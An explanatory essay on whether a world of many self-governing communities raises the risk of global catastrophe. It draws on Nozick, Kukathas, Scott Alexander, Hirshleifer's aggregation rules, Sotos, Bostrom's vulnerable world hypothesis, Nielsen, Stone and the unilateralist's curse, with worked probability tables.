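# Many independent communities and the risk that one of them causes a global catastrophe

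## Self-governing communities and harms that reach all of them

In political philosophy, a plural world is one in which many communities govern themselves by different rules and people are free to choose which of them to live in. Its defenders argue that people disagree too deeply about how to live for any single set of laws to suit them all. Most of the harm a community does falls on its own members or its neighbours, but an epidemic, a nuclear war or a climate disaster that began in one place could reach people everywhere, including those whose own communities had taken every precaution. If any one of many communities can set off such a disaster, everyone has a stake in how many communities there are, how each of them makes decisions, and whether anyone can stop them.

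An autonomous community is a group that sets its own rules and that no outside body can ordinarily overrule, and N is the number of such communities. The reach of a harm is how far it spreads beyond the community that caused it. A village that poisons its own well, for example, causes a harm of short reach. A global harm, such as a pandemic, falls on every community no matter which one sets it off.

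### Frameworks for many communities

The best-known philosophical defence of a world of many different communities is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American libertarian Robert Nozick. Most of the book argues that a state may do little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. The last part asks whether such a minimal state could inspire anyone. Nozick lists some three dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball manager Casey Stengel, and finds it incredible that one kind of life would be best for all of them. He concludes that people with such different temperaments could share a framework, which he calls "meta-utopia", where each group tries to build its own ideal society and none may impose its ideal on the rest.

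Nozick adds an argument for readers who still believe in one best society. He says people and their relations are too complicated for anyone to design it in advance. A better method is to let many communities run at once, with people moving into those they like and leaving or changing those they don't. Nozick calls this a filter, as opposed to a design, and it works only if there are many communities.

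Communities in Nozick's framework need not be libertarian. One may restrict which books circulate, another may regulate sexual conduct, and a kibbutz may require members to give up their earnings if they want to stay. Nozick accepts these restrictions because members chose to join and can leave. He recognizes that "leave if you don't like it" is a hard thing to tell someone whose lifelong community has changed, and suggests that people could contract in advance for compensation.

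Nozick leaves a central authority three jobs. It stops communities from invading one another and seizing people or property, settles conflicts that the parties cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. He did not know what a departing member owes a community that paid for his education, or how much children should learn about ways of life that their parents reject. He said he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations about what form the authority should take or who would control it. He kept the central demands narrow in his later work, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that a society may make only an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights, compulsory for everyone.

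The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reached a similar picture starting from religious toleration. *The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) takes freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society, and argues that such a society is an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy of authority. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of the book, explains that the islands are associations, many of them illiberal, and the sea is the society around them, which is liberal because people may form associations and move between them. In this society, the state gives groups no special help to preserve their culture and does not force them to give their members liberal rights. One of Kukathas's reasons is that pressing diverse groups into a common culture breeds conflict.

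That leaves the centre with very little to do beyond protecting freedom of association and exit. Kukathas is unusual among liberals in thinking these freedoms sufficient as well as necessary. Norton argues against him that leaving is a real option only for people who are educated and can make a living elsewhere, and that the state should step in when parents refuse their children medical care. Without such safeguards, the archipelago could become what Kukathas, quoting a critic, calls a "mosaic of tyrannies".

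*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the most hands-on central body of the three. Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an uncharted chain of islands and gives a free ship to any like-minded group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social-justice activists, Objectivists and dieters each found communities with their own charters. A united government, UniGov, then takes on a growing list of duties. It runs a common military solely to stop invasions, and it keeps communities from broadcasting unwanted media at each other. It flies out anyone who asks to leave, and sends a teacher to every child to explain what other communities exist. It also taxes people who benefit from a high-tax community's schools and then move away. Most relevant here, it deals with externalities, the costs that one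 party's activity puts on others. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens to destroy others, UniGov makes them stop, by force if necessary.

### Why the rule against harming outsiders comes under strain

None of these writers would let a community do whatever it liked to the others. The blog Survey & Range treats all three as one line of thought, which starts from the liberal principle that a person may do anything that does not harm others and applies it to whole communities. The ban on harming outsiders follows from the argument for self-government. Members have agreed to live under their community's rules, or at least have stayed when they could have left, and this excuses rules that would otherwise look oppressive. Outsiders have done neither, so the argument does not justify controlling or harming them.

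So a community that caused a global catastrophe would have broken the rules of any of these schemes. The difficulty is enforcing those rules in time to prevent the catastrophe. People can't escape a global harm by leaving for another community, because the harm reaches every community. Punishment would come too late to protect anyone, and there may be no court left to impose it.

Compensation fares no better, as Nozick's own discussion of risk between individuals makes clear. He sets out three ways to treat an act that might injure someone who has not agreed to it:

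- forbid the act and punish it, whether or not any injury follows;
- permit it, provided that the agent compensates those whom it actually injures;
- permit it, provided that the agent compensates everyone whom it exposes to the risk.

The two permissive options suit a factory that may damage its neighbours' houses. But Nozick concedes that money may not make up for some injuries, and that an agent may be unable to pay for others. Both problems are extreme in a global catastrophe, so prohibition seems to be the only option left. It requires a rule for which acts are prohibited.

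Nozick admits that he does not know at what probability a risk of violating someone's rights becomes a violation itself. He considers a rule that an act is wrong if the expected harm to the victim, meaning its probability multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed value. He then points out that a tradition which counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no natural place to set that value. The rule has a further defect for harms of global reach, which Nozick does not discuss. Because it is applied to each victim separately, a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident that kills only one person counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone.

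Small risks also add up. Nozick observes that many acts may each be too unlikely to cause harm to frighten anybody, but together carry a serious probability of it. If a different person performs each act, no single person is responsible for the total. Banning every such act would be needlessly strict, since the world could safely bear some of them. But some unified body would have to choose which ones to allow, and he admits that people living without a state have none. Communities under his framework do have a central authority, but its job is to handle invasions, disputes and exits. Rationing dangerous activity among communities would be a far larger task.

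Alexander does give his central body, UniGov, that kind of job, and carbon is the easiest case for it because emissions build up over decades. UniGov can measure them, warn the emitter and send in the military while it can still limit the damage. An accident that does most of its damage within a week leaves no time for these steps. To prevent one, an authority would have to act inside the community in response to a risk, before any outsider had been harmed.

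Alexander also explains why that step is uncomfortable. He distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers little beyond violence and theft, from a loose one, which includes indirect harms to the fabric of society. He argues that under the loose principle, every faction can call its opponents' way of life harmful, and the old battles for control resume. A power to stop risky conduct before it hurts anyone falls somewhere between the two principles. How much self-government communities would lose to it depends on how many activities have global reach. If there were only a few, the central body could watch those and leave the rest of communal life alone, but if there were many, communities might have little left to decide for themselves.

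### Sum, minimum and maximum

Carbon also differs from a sudden accident in its aggregation rule, which is the rule that turns many separate contributions or decisions into one result for everybody. Economists first studied such rules for public goods, such as flood defence, which everyone in a place enjoys whether or not he paid for them. They traditionally assumed that contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are common and matter in practice. His leading example is Anarchia, a low-lying island with no government. Each resident owns a slice of land running down to the shore and decides how high to build the dyke along his own stretch. The sea comes in at the lowest section and floods the whole island, so the height of that section sets the level of protection for all.

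He called this the weakest-link rule. Under the opposite rule, called best-shot, only the largest contribution counts. If N communities contribute x₁ to x_N and everyone enjoys the amount X, three imaginary communities might fare as follows.

| Aggregation rule | Formula | Three contributions | Result for all | Effect of one more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N | Emission cuts of 10, 30 and 60 million tonnes | A cut of 100 million tonnes | Another 10 million tonnes helps equally, whoever cuts it |
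| Minimum (weakest link) | X = min(x₁, …, x_N) | Dyke sections of 4, 3 and 1 metres | Protection up to 1 metre | Raising the 4-metre section does nothing; raising the 1-metre section to 2 protects everyone up to 2 |
| Maximum (best shot) | X = max(x₁, …, x_N) | Vaccines that are 20, 50 and 90 per cent effective | A vaccine that is 90 per cent effective | Improving the middle vaccine to 80 per cent adds nothing |

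Under the weakest-link rule, Hirshleifer remarks, each contributor has a veto over the total. If one resident of Anarchia builds nothing, everyone else's work is wasted. Whether this leads people to neglect their dykes or tend them more carefully depends on incentives, and economists are less pessimistic about it than one might expect.

The pure minimum is an extreme case, as Hirshleifer noted in his 1985 correction to one of the paper's diagrams. In a real dyke, a short low stretch lets in less water than a long one, so the higher sections usually still do some good. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) describe softened versions, "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which the smallest or the largest contribution counts most but the others also matter. They find such goods common in cooperation between countries and include dyke building among their examples.

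In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the three rules to the reliability of systems, with teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. In his model, agent i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains a value vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F(x₁, x₂)), where F combines the two agents' efforts and P rises with F. Agent i's expected payoff is therefore P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian calls his three versions of F total effort (the sum), weakest link (the minimum) and best shot (the maximum), and illustrates them with the defences of a city. Under total effort, the city has one wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work together. Under weakest link, the wall is uneven and the enemy will cross it at its lowest point. Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest matters. He adds that many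 systems mix these cases.

This version is useful for studying catastrophes because it deals in probabilities, so low effort makes disaster more likely but not certain. It also lets Varian ask what happens when more agents join, and his answer depends on whether they are alike. If each newcomer's cost of effort is drawn at random, a larger group will tend to include an agent with a higher cost than anyone in a smaller group. Reliability under the weakest-link rule depends on that agent's effort, so it falls as the group grows, whereas under total effort it depends on the agent with the lowest cost and therefore rises. If all the agents have the same costs and values, reliability under the weakest-link rule stays the same however many there are, because another identical agent does not lower the minimum effort.

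### Three meanings of "weakest link"

That last result will surprise readers who think of a chain, which becomes more likely to break with every added link. They are surprised because people use "weakest link" for three different mechanisms, and a change in N affects each of them differently. The island's dyke can illustrate all three.

**The lowest of many efforts.** Under Hirshleifer's rule, the lowest effort determines how well everyone is protected. If communities build sections of an island's sea wall 4, 3 and 1 metres high, the island is protected only up to 1 metre. Chance does not affect the result, and anyone who can measure the wall can find the lowest section and its owner. Adding communities reduces protection only if a newcomer builds lower than all the existing ones.

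**The chance that at least one safeguard fails.** Now suppose every section is 4 metres high and each of the three communities keeps a gate in its section. In any given storm, each gate has a 10 per cent chance of jamming open, independently of the others, and one open gate floods the island. All three gates hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the island floods in 27.1 per cent of storms. Adding another equally reliable gate would raise the risk further, even though no community is careless.

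If each of N communities has the same chance p of triggering a global disaster in a given period, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The argument that more communities mean more danger starts from this formula.

Engineers have confused these two mechanisms before. A textbook passage on the site Technocrazed describes a design team that assumed its system would be as reliable as its least reliable component. This was too optimistic, because the stronger components sometimes failed while the weak ones survived. The team then switched to an even more optimistic rule, taking the average reliability of the parts. If a system needs all three of its parts, and they work 99, 95 and 90 per cent of the time, the first rule gives 90 per cent and the second almost 95, but the correct figure is the product of the three, just under 85 per cent.

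**The most favourable of many estimates.** Suppose the island's walls are sound and its gates never jam. Someone proposes cutting a channel through the dyke to let ships in, and any of the three communities may cut it through its own section. All three want what is best for the island. The channel would do harm, worth −3 on a common scale, but nobody knows this, and each community makes its own honest estimate. The estimates are −6, −4 and +1. Their average is exactly right, and two of the communities oppose the channel, but the third cuts it because its own estimate is positive.

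In this last case the highest of the three estimates decides the outcome, so in formal terms it is closer to a best shot than to a weakest link. It can be mistaken for a weakest link because the least cautious community is also the most confident one. But raising the lowest wall or making the gates more reliable would not have kept the channel from being cut. The islanders lacked a rule about who may decide. A unilateralist situation is one in which any one member of a group can bring about, or block, an outcome for all, whatever the others think. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of such groups to act too often, because the member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Let e be the chance that a well-meaning community wrongly judges a harmful act to be good. It differs from p, which also includes accidents, negligence and malice, so a community with excellent safeguards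 and no ill will can still have a high e.

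## The case that more independent communities mean more danger

On the island whose gates sometimes jam, each added gate makes floods more frequent, even though none of the islanders is careless. Some writers claim that the same reasoning applies to the world. Once a technology lets any one community destroy all the others, they argue, the number of communities can make disaster close to certain, even if each community is careful and very few people mean any harm.

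### One century and many communities

Here p is measured over a century. As with the gates, if the communities' risks are independent, the chance that none of the N communities causes a disaster in that time is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p is 1 per cent. A single community would then go ten thousand years on average before causing a disaster, longer than recorded history. The middle column below gives the risk for larger numbers of communities, and the last column gives the p each would need to keep the total risk at 1 per cent.

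| Communities (N) | Chance of a global disaster in a century if p is 1% | p needed to hold that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | about 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 0.001% |

The chance of at least one trigger in a century passes one half at 69 communities. With 100 communities, the expected number of triggers is one per century, but the chance of at least one is 63 per cent, because some centuries would have none and others two or more.

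The last column shows p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N), where R is the total risk. For small risks this is roughly R divided by N. For a hundred communities to be as safe together as one community with a p of 1 per cent, each must therefore reduce its risk to about one in ten thousand a century. No community has a record long enough to show that it has done so. If 99 succeed and the last stays at 1 per cent, the total is almost 2 per cent, because that one community adds about as much risk as the other 99 together.

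### Adding time

A civilisation that survives one century faces the risk again in the next. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2018) calculated how long a civilisation can expect to last under this recurring risk. He suspected that biotechnology ends civilisations, which would explain why astronomers find no sign of others. In his model, E is the number of individuals, coalitions or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year.

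Over y years there are E × y chances for disaster, so civilisation survives with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). The median lifetime is the y at which this probability equals one half, which is y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the median is about 0.69 / (E × P).

If each of 100 communities has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, its risk over a century is close to 1 per cent. The number of communities, E, multiplied by the annual probability for each, P, is then 0.01, and the median time until a catastrophe is about 69 years. The risk that one has happened reaches 1 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after about five. The median depends only on the product of E and P, so if ten times as many communities acquire the means to cause a catastrophe, P must fall to a tenth of its value to keep the median the same.

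To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He reasons that if somebody discovered a genetic technique that could end civilisation, people like these could use it. If E is 180,000 and P is one in ten million, the formula gives human civilisation a median survival time of under 40 years. If P is one in a hundred million, it gives under 400 years. Sotos therefore puts the median at decades to centuries.

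He also imagines hospitals that employ perhaps a million people to engineer viruses for individual patients. With E at a million and P at one in a billion, which he calls optimistic, the median lifetime is about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10^24, roughly the number of stars in the visible universe, would remain. These figures hold E constant, but if E grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

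Sotos keeps the model simple by assuming that E and P never change, that the entities act independently, that the technology never fails, and that its first use ends civilisation. He leaves out any effect that near misses might have on people's behaviour. The model represents better defences as a lower E, but he doubts that they would come in time, since doctors would have to detect an attack, develop a remedy, and make and deliver billions of doses before the agent took hold.

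Sotos's inputs are much weaker than his formula. The PubMed figure counts people who might have the skill to use a technique that nobody has yet described, and no data support any particular value of P. Sotos adds that his lifetimes are the best case for a given average P. That holds if P varies between entities, because one entity bent on destruction is enough to cause a catastrophe, however mild the rest are, but it fails if all entities share one P whose value is uncertain. Suppose 100 communities each have the same probability p of causing a disaster over the century, and p is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent. The average p is 1 per cent, but the chance of disaster is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if p were known to be 1 per cent.

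His E also differs from the number of communities. For nuclear weapons he sets E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the world has far more states. For biotechnology he counts individuals, and splitting a country in two does not increase the number of biologists. His model is therefore an argument against a plural world in particular only if having many communities gives more people access to dangerous technology or reduces supervision of those who have it.

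### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives reasons to think that supervision is the weak point. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and people cannot put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments might have banned glass and searched homes, but many cities would still have been destroyed. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

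His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake;
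- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He deliberately chose a threshold below extinction because he thinks people who distrust surveillance or world government might reasonably accept more of either to avoid disasters of that size.

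Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and the number of communities affects them in different ways. In "easy nukes", destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual can cause it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people today. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether it would take a thousand such people or just one to devastate civilisation with a new technology. The risk also depends on the weapon's reach. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five could build a small nuclear device in a year, but Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years if the same team could in the same time make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

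"Safe first strike" covers cases where powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use destructive weapons. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after an attack. Had the submarines been easy to find, whoever struck first would have had the advantage, and fear alone could have started a war. Each additional nuclear power would then give the others one more state to fear, so p for each of them might rise with N. "Worse global warming" covers cases where a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary gain, and the harms add up. If there are more, smaller communities, each causes a smaller share of the damage and has less reason to stop.

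The remaining kind, "surprising strangelets", is named after a hypothetical physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The danger is hidden, as part of it was in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers had calculated. By Bostrom's definition, the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate. Uniting the world's communities would therefore not have saved them, so this part of his hypothesis doesn't support the claim that more independent communities mean more danger.

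Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds them insufficient. Stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. Secrecy fails because secrets leak or somebody rediscovers them. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in when it detects any. If the cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

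Policing within each community would not be enough to prevent a global harm. Ninety-nine communities could each have perfect surveillance and still be killed by a pathogen from a hundredth that had refused to install it. Prevention is then a weakest-link good, like the island's dyke, and an autonomous community is free to contribute nothing. Bostrom's global governance would have to be strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to break agreements or not sign them, so no community would be autonomous in the matters that governance covered.

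Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He calls that an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of his two remedies, since he takes those dangers to be well known. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that invention is not a random draw from an urn. Technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers can chart, so people might locate the black balls and avoid drawing them. Bostrom allows that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour. But a map would help only if every community capable of drawing a black ball agreed not to.

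### Nielsen's examination

Much of the argument now depends on whether such technologies are possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls them "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways to cause catastrophe. Sceptics can reply that if ruin were so easy, it would already have happened by chance and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen thinks this reply is weak because chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the chemistry can deliberately make the dangerous ones.

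Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they learned enough chemistry, any of them could set the sand alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Still, the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for its entire history without anybody suspecting it, and how people could need the same knowledge to see the danger as to cause it.

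Nielsen proposes a counterpart to Bostrom's claim, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or world governance. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. Neither is testable in the usual way, because they concern all the technologies that people might ever reach. Which one is true also depends on more than physics. Whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have, and a fire is less dangerous in a town with fire engines and building codes. So the p of a given technology depends partly on what communities have done to prepare for it.

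Nielsen is much more hesitant about the remedy. He believed in a friendly world for most of his life and now doubts that open, aggressive scientific research should continue forever, but he suspects there are alternatives to universal surveillance. If surveillance does prove necessary, he would like people to design a "provably beneficial" kind, with very strong guarantees of existing liberties and the power to detect only catastrophic threats. He does not say how to build it. He is somewhat encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room for improvement.

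### Settling other stars

People sometimes propose space settlement as a solution to this problem, since a disaster on Earth would not kill people on Mars. Sotos modelled each planet as a separate civilisation for that reason. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, agrees that settlement protects against asteroid strikes, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, and that spreading over many stars protects against exploding stars. But he lists other harms that might spread through a whole galaxy, including self-replicating machines that destroy any civilisation they find, and vacuum decay, in which a region of space drops to a lower energy state and expands at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it meets.

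Nobody knows whether these harms are possible. Stone guesses that there is a 75 per cent chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation and a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is real. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 physics experts, who on average gave a 46 per cent chance that our vacuum could decay at all, with one cluster of answers below 10 per cent and another above 70. The essay *Destroying the universe* puts that chance at around 90 per cent, but says that even a civilisation the size of a galaxy probably couldn't trigger the decay deliberately.

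If even one such harm is possible, Stone argues, a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent star systems is effectively certain to suffer it eventually. With 100 million systems, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent a century would require each system's chance of causing the harm to be about one in ten billion per century. He thinks those responsible need not be wicked, and that their most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in terms of time. If 100 billion systems were settled, every century would carry as much undefendable risk as 100 billion centuries with a single system. In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog named the idea the vulnerable universe hypothesis.

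Adding settlements therefore lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of being wiped out by a local disaster and a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering one that kills everybody. With a single settlement, the risk of extinction is about 10 per cent per century. With three it falls to 0.4 per cent, because local disasters are unlikely to wipe out all three in the same century. It then rises to 1 per cent with ten settlements and 9.5 per cent with a hundred. The best number of settlements depends on the two probabilities, but it is finite if a disaster that starts in one settlement really can reach all the others.

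Stone argues that a government able to prevent these disasters would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every way a galaxy-wide disaster could be caused, observe all activity that could lead to one, and have the power to stop anyone whose activity did. It would also have to deal with any alien civilisations that emerged. Stone says that some of these conditions describe God, and admits that the idea has "very authoritarian vibes". He wants a long period of reflection before anyone sets out, because signals between stars take years and a colony that has left may never accept such a government.

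In a 2026 sequel, Stone looked for a less drastic solution. He attributes the danger to actors in space being powerful, numerous and divergent in their aims, and says that removing any one of these features would reduce it. A cap on the resources each civilisation may own could keep them all too weak to trigger the disasters that take enormous energy, but somebody would have to enforce it, or the civilisations would have to police one another. Sending similar artificial intelligences to every star might keep their aims alike, although one shared flaw could then cause them all to fail. People might also stay near home and send out only machines to gather energy, or live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect the outside. By then Stone was less certain that the threat exists. His estimate of the chance that such disasters are both real and able to end a galactic civilisation varied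 between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day.

### The premises of the argument

Nobody disputes the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, but we need four further assumptions to conclude from it that a large number of communities is enough to bring disaster. Each of those assumptions can be challenged.

The argument first assumes that p stays the same as N grows. Suppose a country with a p of 1 per cent breaks into ten, and the ten share out the laboratories and weapons it already had. Each might then have a p of about 0.1 per cent, and the total would still be about 1 per cent. The danger grows with N only if new communities bring new means of destruction or take less care with the old ones. Over longer spans, the argument also assumes that p stays constant over time. Ćirković suggests that it may not, because totalitarian rule can itself drive people into the apocalyptic residual.

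Multiplying the communities' chances of staying safe also requires their risks to be independent. If 100 communities with a p of 1 per cent always failed together or not at all, the chance of disaster in a century would be 1 per cent. If no two of them ever failed in the same century, it would be 100 per cent. The 63 per cent figure lies between these limits.

A disaster in one community becomes a global disaster only if it spreads worldwide. If every disaster stayed inside the community that caused it, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 communities suffered one during the century, but the chance that all of them did would be 0.01^100, which is effectively zero. For harms that reach neighbours but stop at an ocean or a closed border, an extra community far away adds little danger.

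Finally, the calculation holds only if communities don't react to warnings. It uses the same p every year, so it leaves out the possibility that communities learn from a narrow escape or step in when they see another preparing something dangerous. Since a complete catastrophe would leave no survivors to learn from it, lessons would have to come from smaller accidents and failed attempts. Some technologies would produce many of these before a disaster, but with others the first accident might kill everyone.

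## How well-meaning communities still act too often

Much of the danger in Sotos's and Bostrom's accounts comes from accidents, or from the few people who would welcome a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that communities would take too many harmful steps even if their laboratories never leaked, none of them wished another harm, and each took a step that affects everybody only if it believed the step would be good for all.

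In one of their examples, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost one degree. The twentieth nation meant well, but its estimate was the most favourable, and under the single-actor rule any one member's choice is enough for an act to happen. The islanders who cut a shipping channel through their own stretch of dyke made the same kind of mistake.

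### The winner's curse

People who study auctions have known a version of this problem for decades. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who noticed in 1971 that drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned less than the industry expected. Suppose several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each asks its own experts how much oil is there. Even if the experts are right on average, some will guess too high, and their companies will tend to bid the most, so the winner is likely to overpay. *On Competitive Bidding* later confirmed the engineers' claim mathematically and found that it holds much more generally.

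Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students, selling jars of coins and other objects. Each was worth $8, which the students did not know. On average they guessed too low, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. In other experiments, bidders in groups of three to five usually made a profit, but those in groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, where a model of rational bidding predicted a profit of $4.68. The students bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have been more cautious.

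The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another, with different assumptions about interest rates and prices, found that the companies made money, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to communities that want whatever is best for everyone, whereas a bidder wants the prize for itself. A company that overpays loses its own money and may learn to bid lower, though Thaler reports that only 5 of 69 students learned to avoid the mistake in a takeover game they played twenty times. When a community overestimates the value of an act with global effects, all the others share the loss, and they may not get another chance.

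### The model

Let V be the true value of an act to everybody, where zero means that the act makes no difference. Nobody knows V, so each community makes its own estimate, which equals V plus an error d. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

A community goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens when its error is larger than −V. If the act is harmful, V is negative and going ahead is a mistake. The chance that one community makes this mistake is therefore

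e = 1 − F(−V).

It holds back with probability 1 − e, which is F(−V). As with the island's jamming gates, the chance that at least one of N communities acts is then

1 − (1 − e)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is 0.841, so a single community would make the right decision 84 per cent of the time, and e is 15.9 per cent. The table applies the same formula to larger numbers of communities and to two more harmful acts.

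| Communities (N) | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 12.6% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that when V = −1, the probability that at least one agent acts passes 50 per cent "for just four agents". The formula gives 49.9 per cent for four agents, so five are needed to pass 50 per cent.

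Very harmful acts are easier to recognise, so fewer communities misjudge them. But V in this table is measured in units of the typical error, so an act with a value of −3 belongs in the first column if estimates of it are typically off by 3. The risk depends on how harmful the act is relative to how uncertain people are about it, and this raises the risk from rare catastrophes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on extreme disasters, so estimates depend heavily on which model people use. Different actors will then reach very different views, which makes the curse worse.

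Adding communities also changes which acts cause the greatest expected loss, meaning an act's harm multiplied by the chance that at least one community does it. With five communities, the expected loss is greatest for acts with a V of about −1, because it is rare for any of the five to do something worse. With a hundred, it is greatest at about −2.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* includes a short proof that the chance of a mistake rises towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the act's harm exceeds it. For example, if no estimate is ever off by more than 2, no community will go ahead with an act whose V is −3, even in a world of a million communities. Normally distributed errors have no maximum size, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish one for an untried technology.

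More proposals raise the risk in the same way as more communities. If five communities consider an act whose V is −2, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. If they consider ten different proposals of that kind and judge each one afresh, the chance that at least one proposal goes ahead is 68 per cent.

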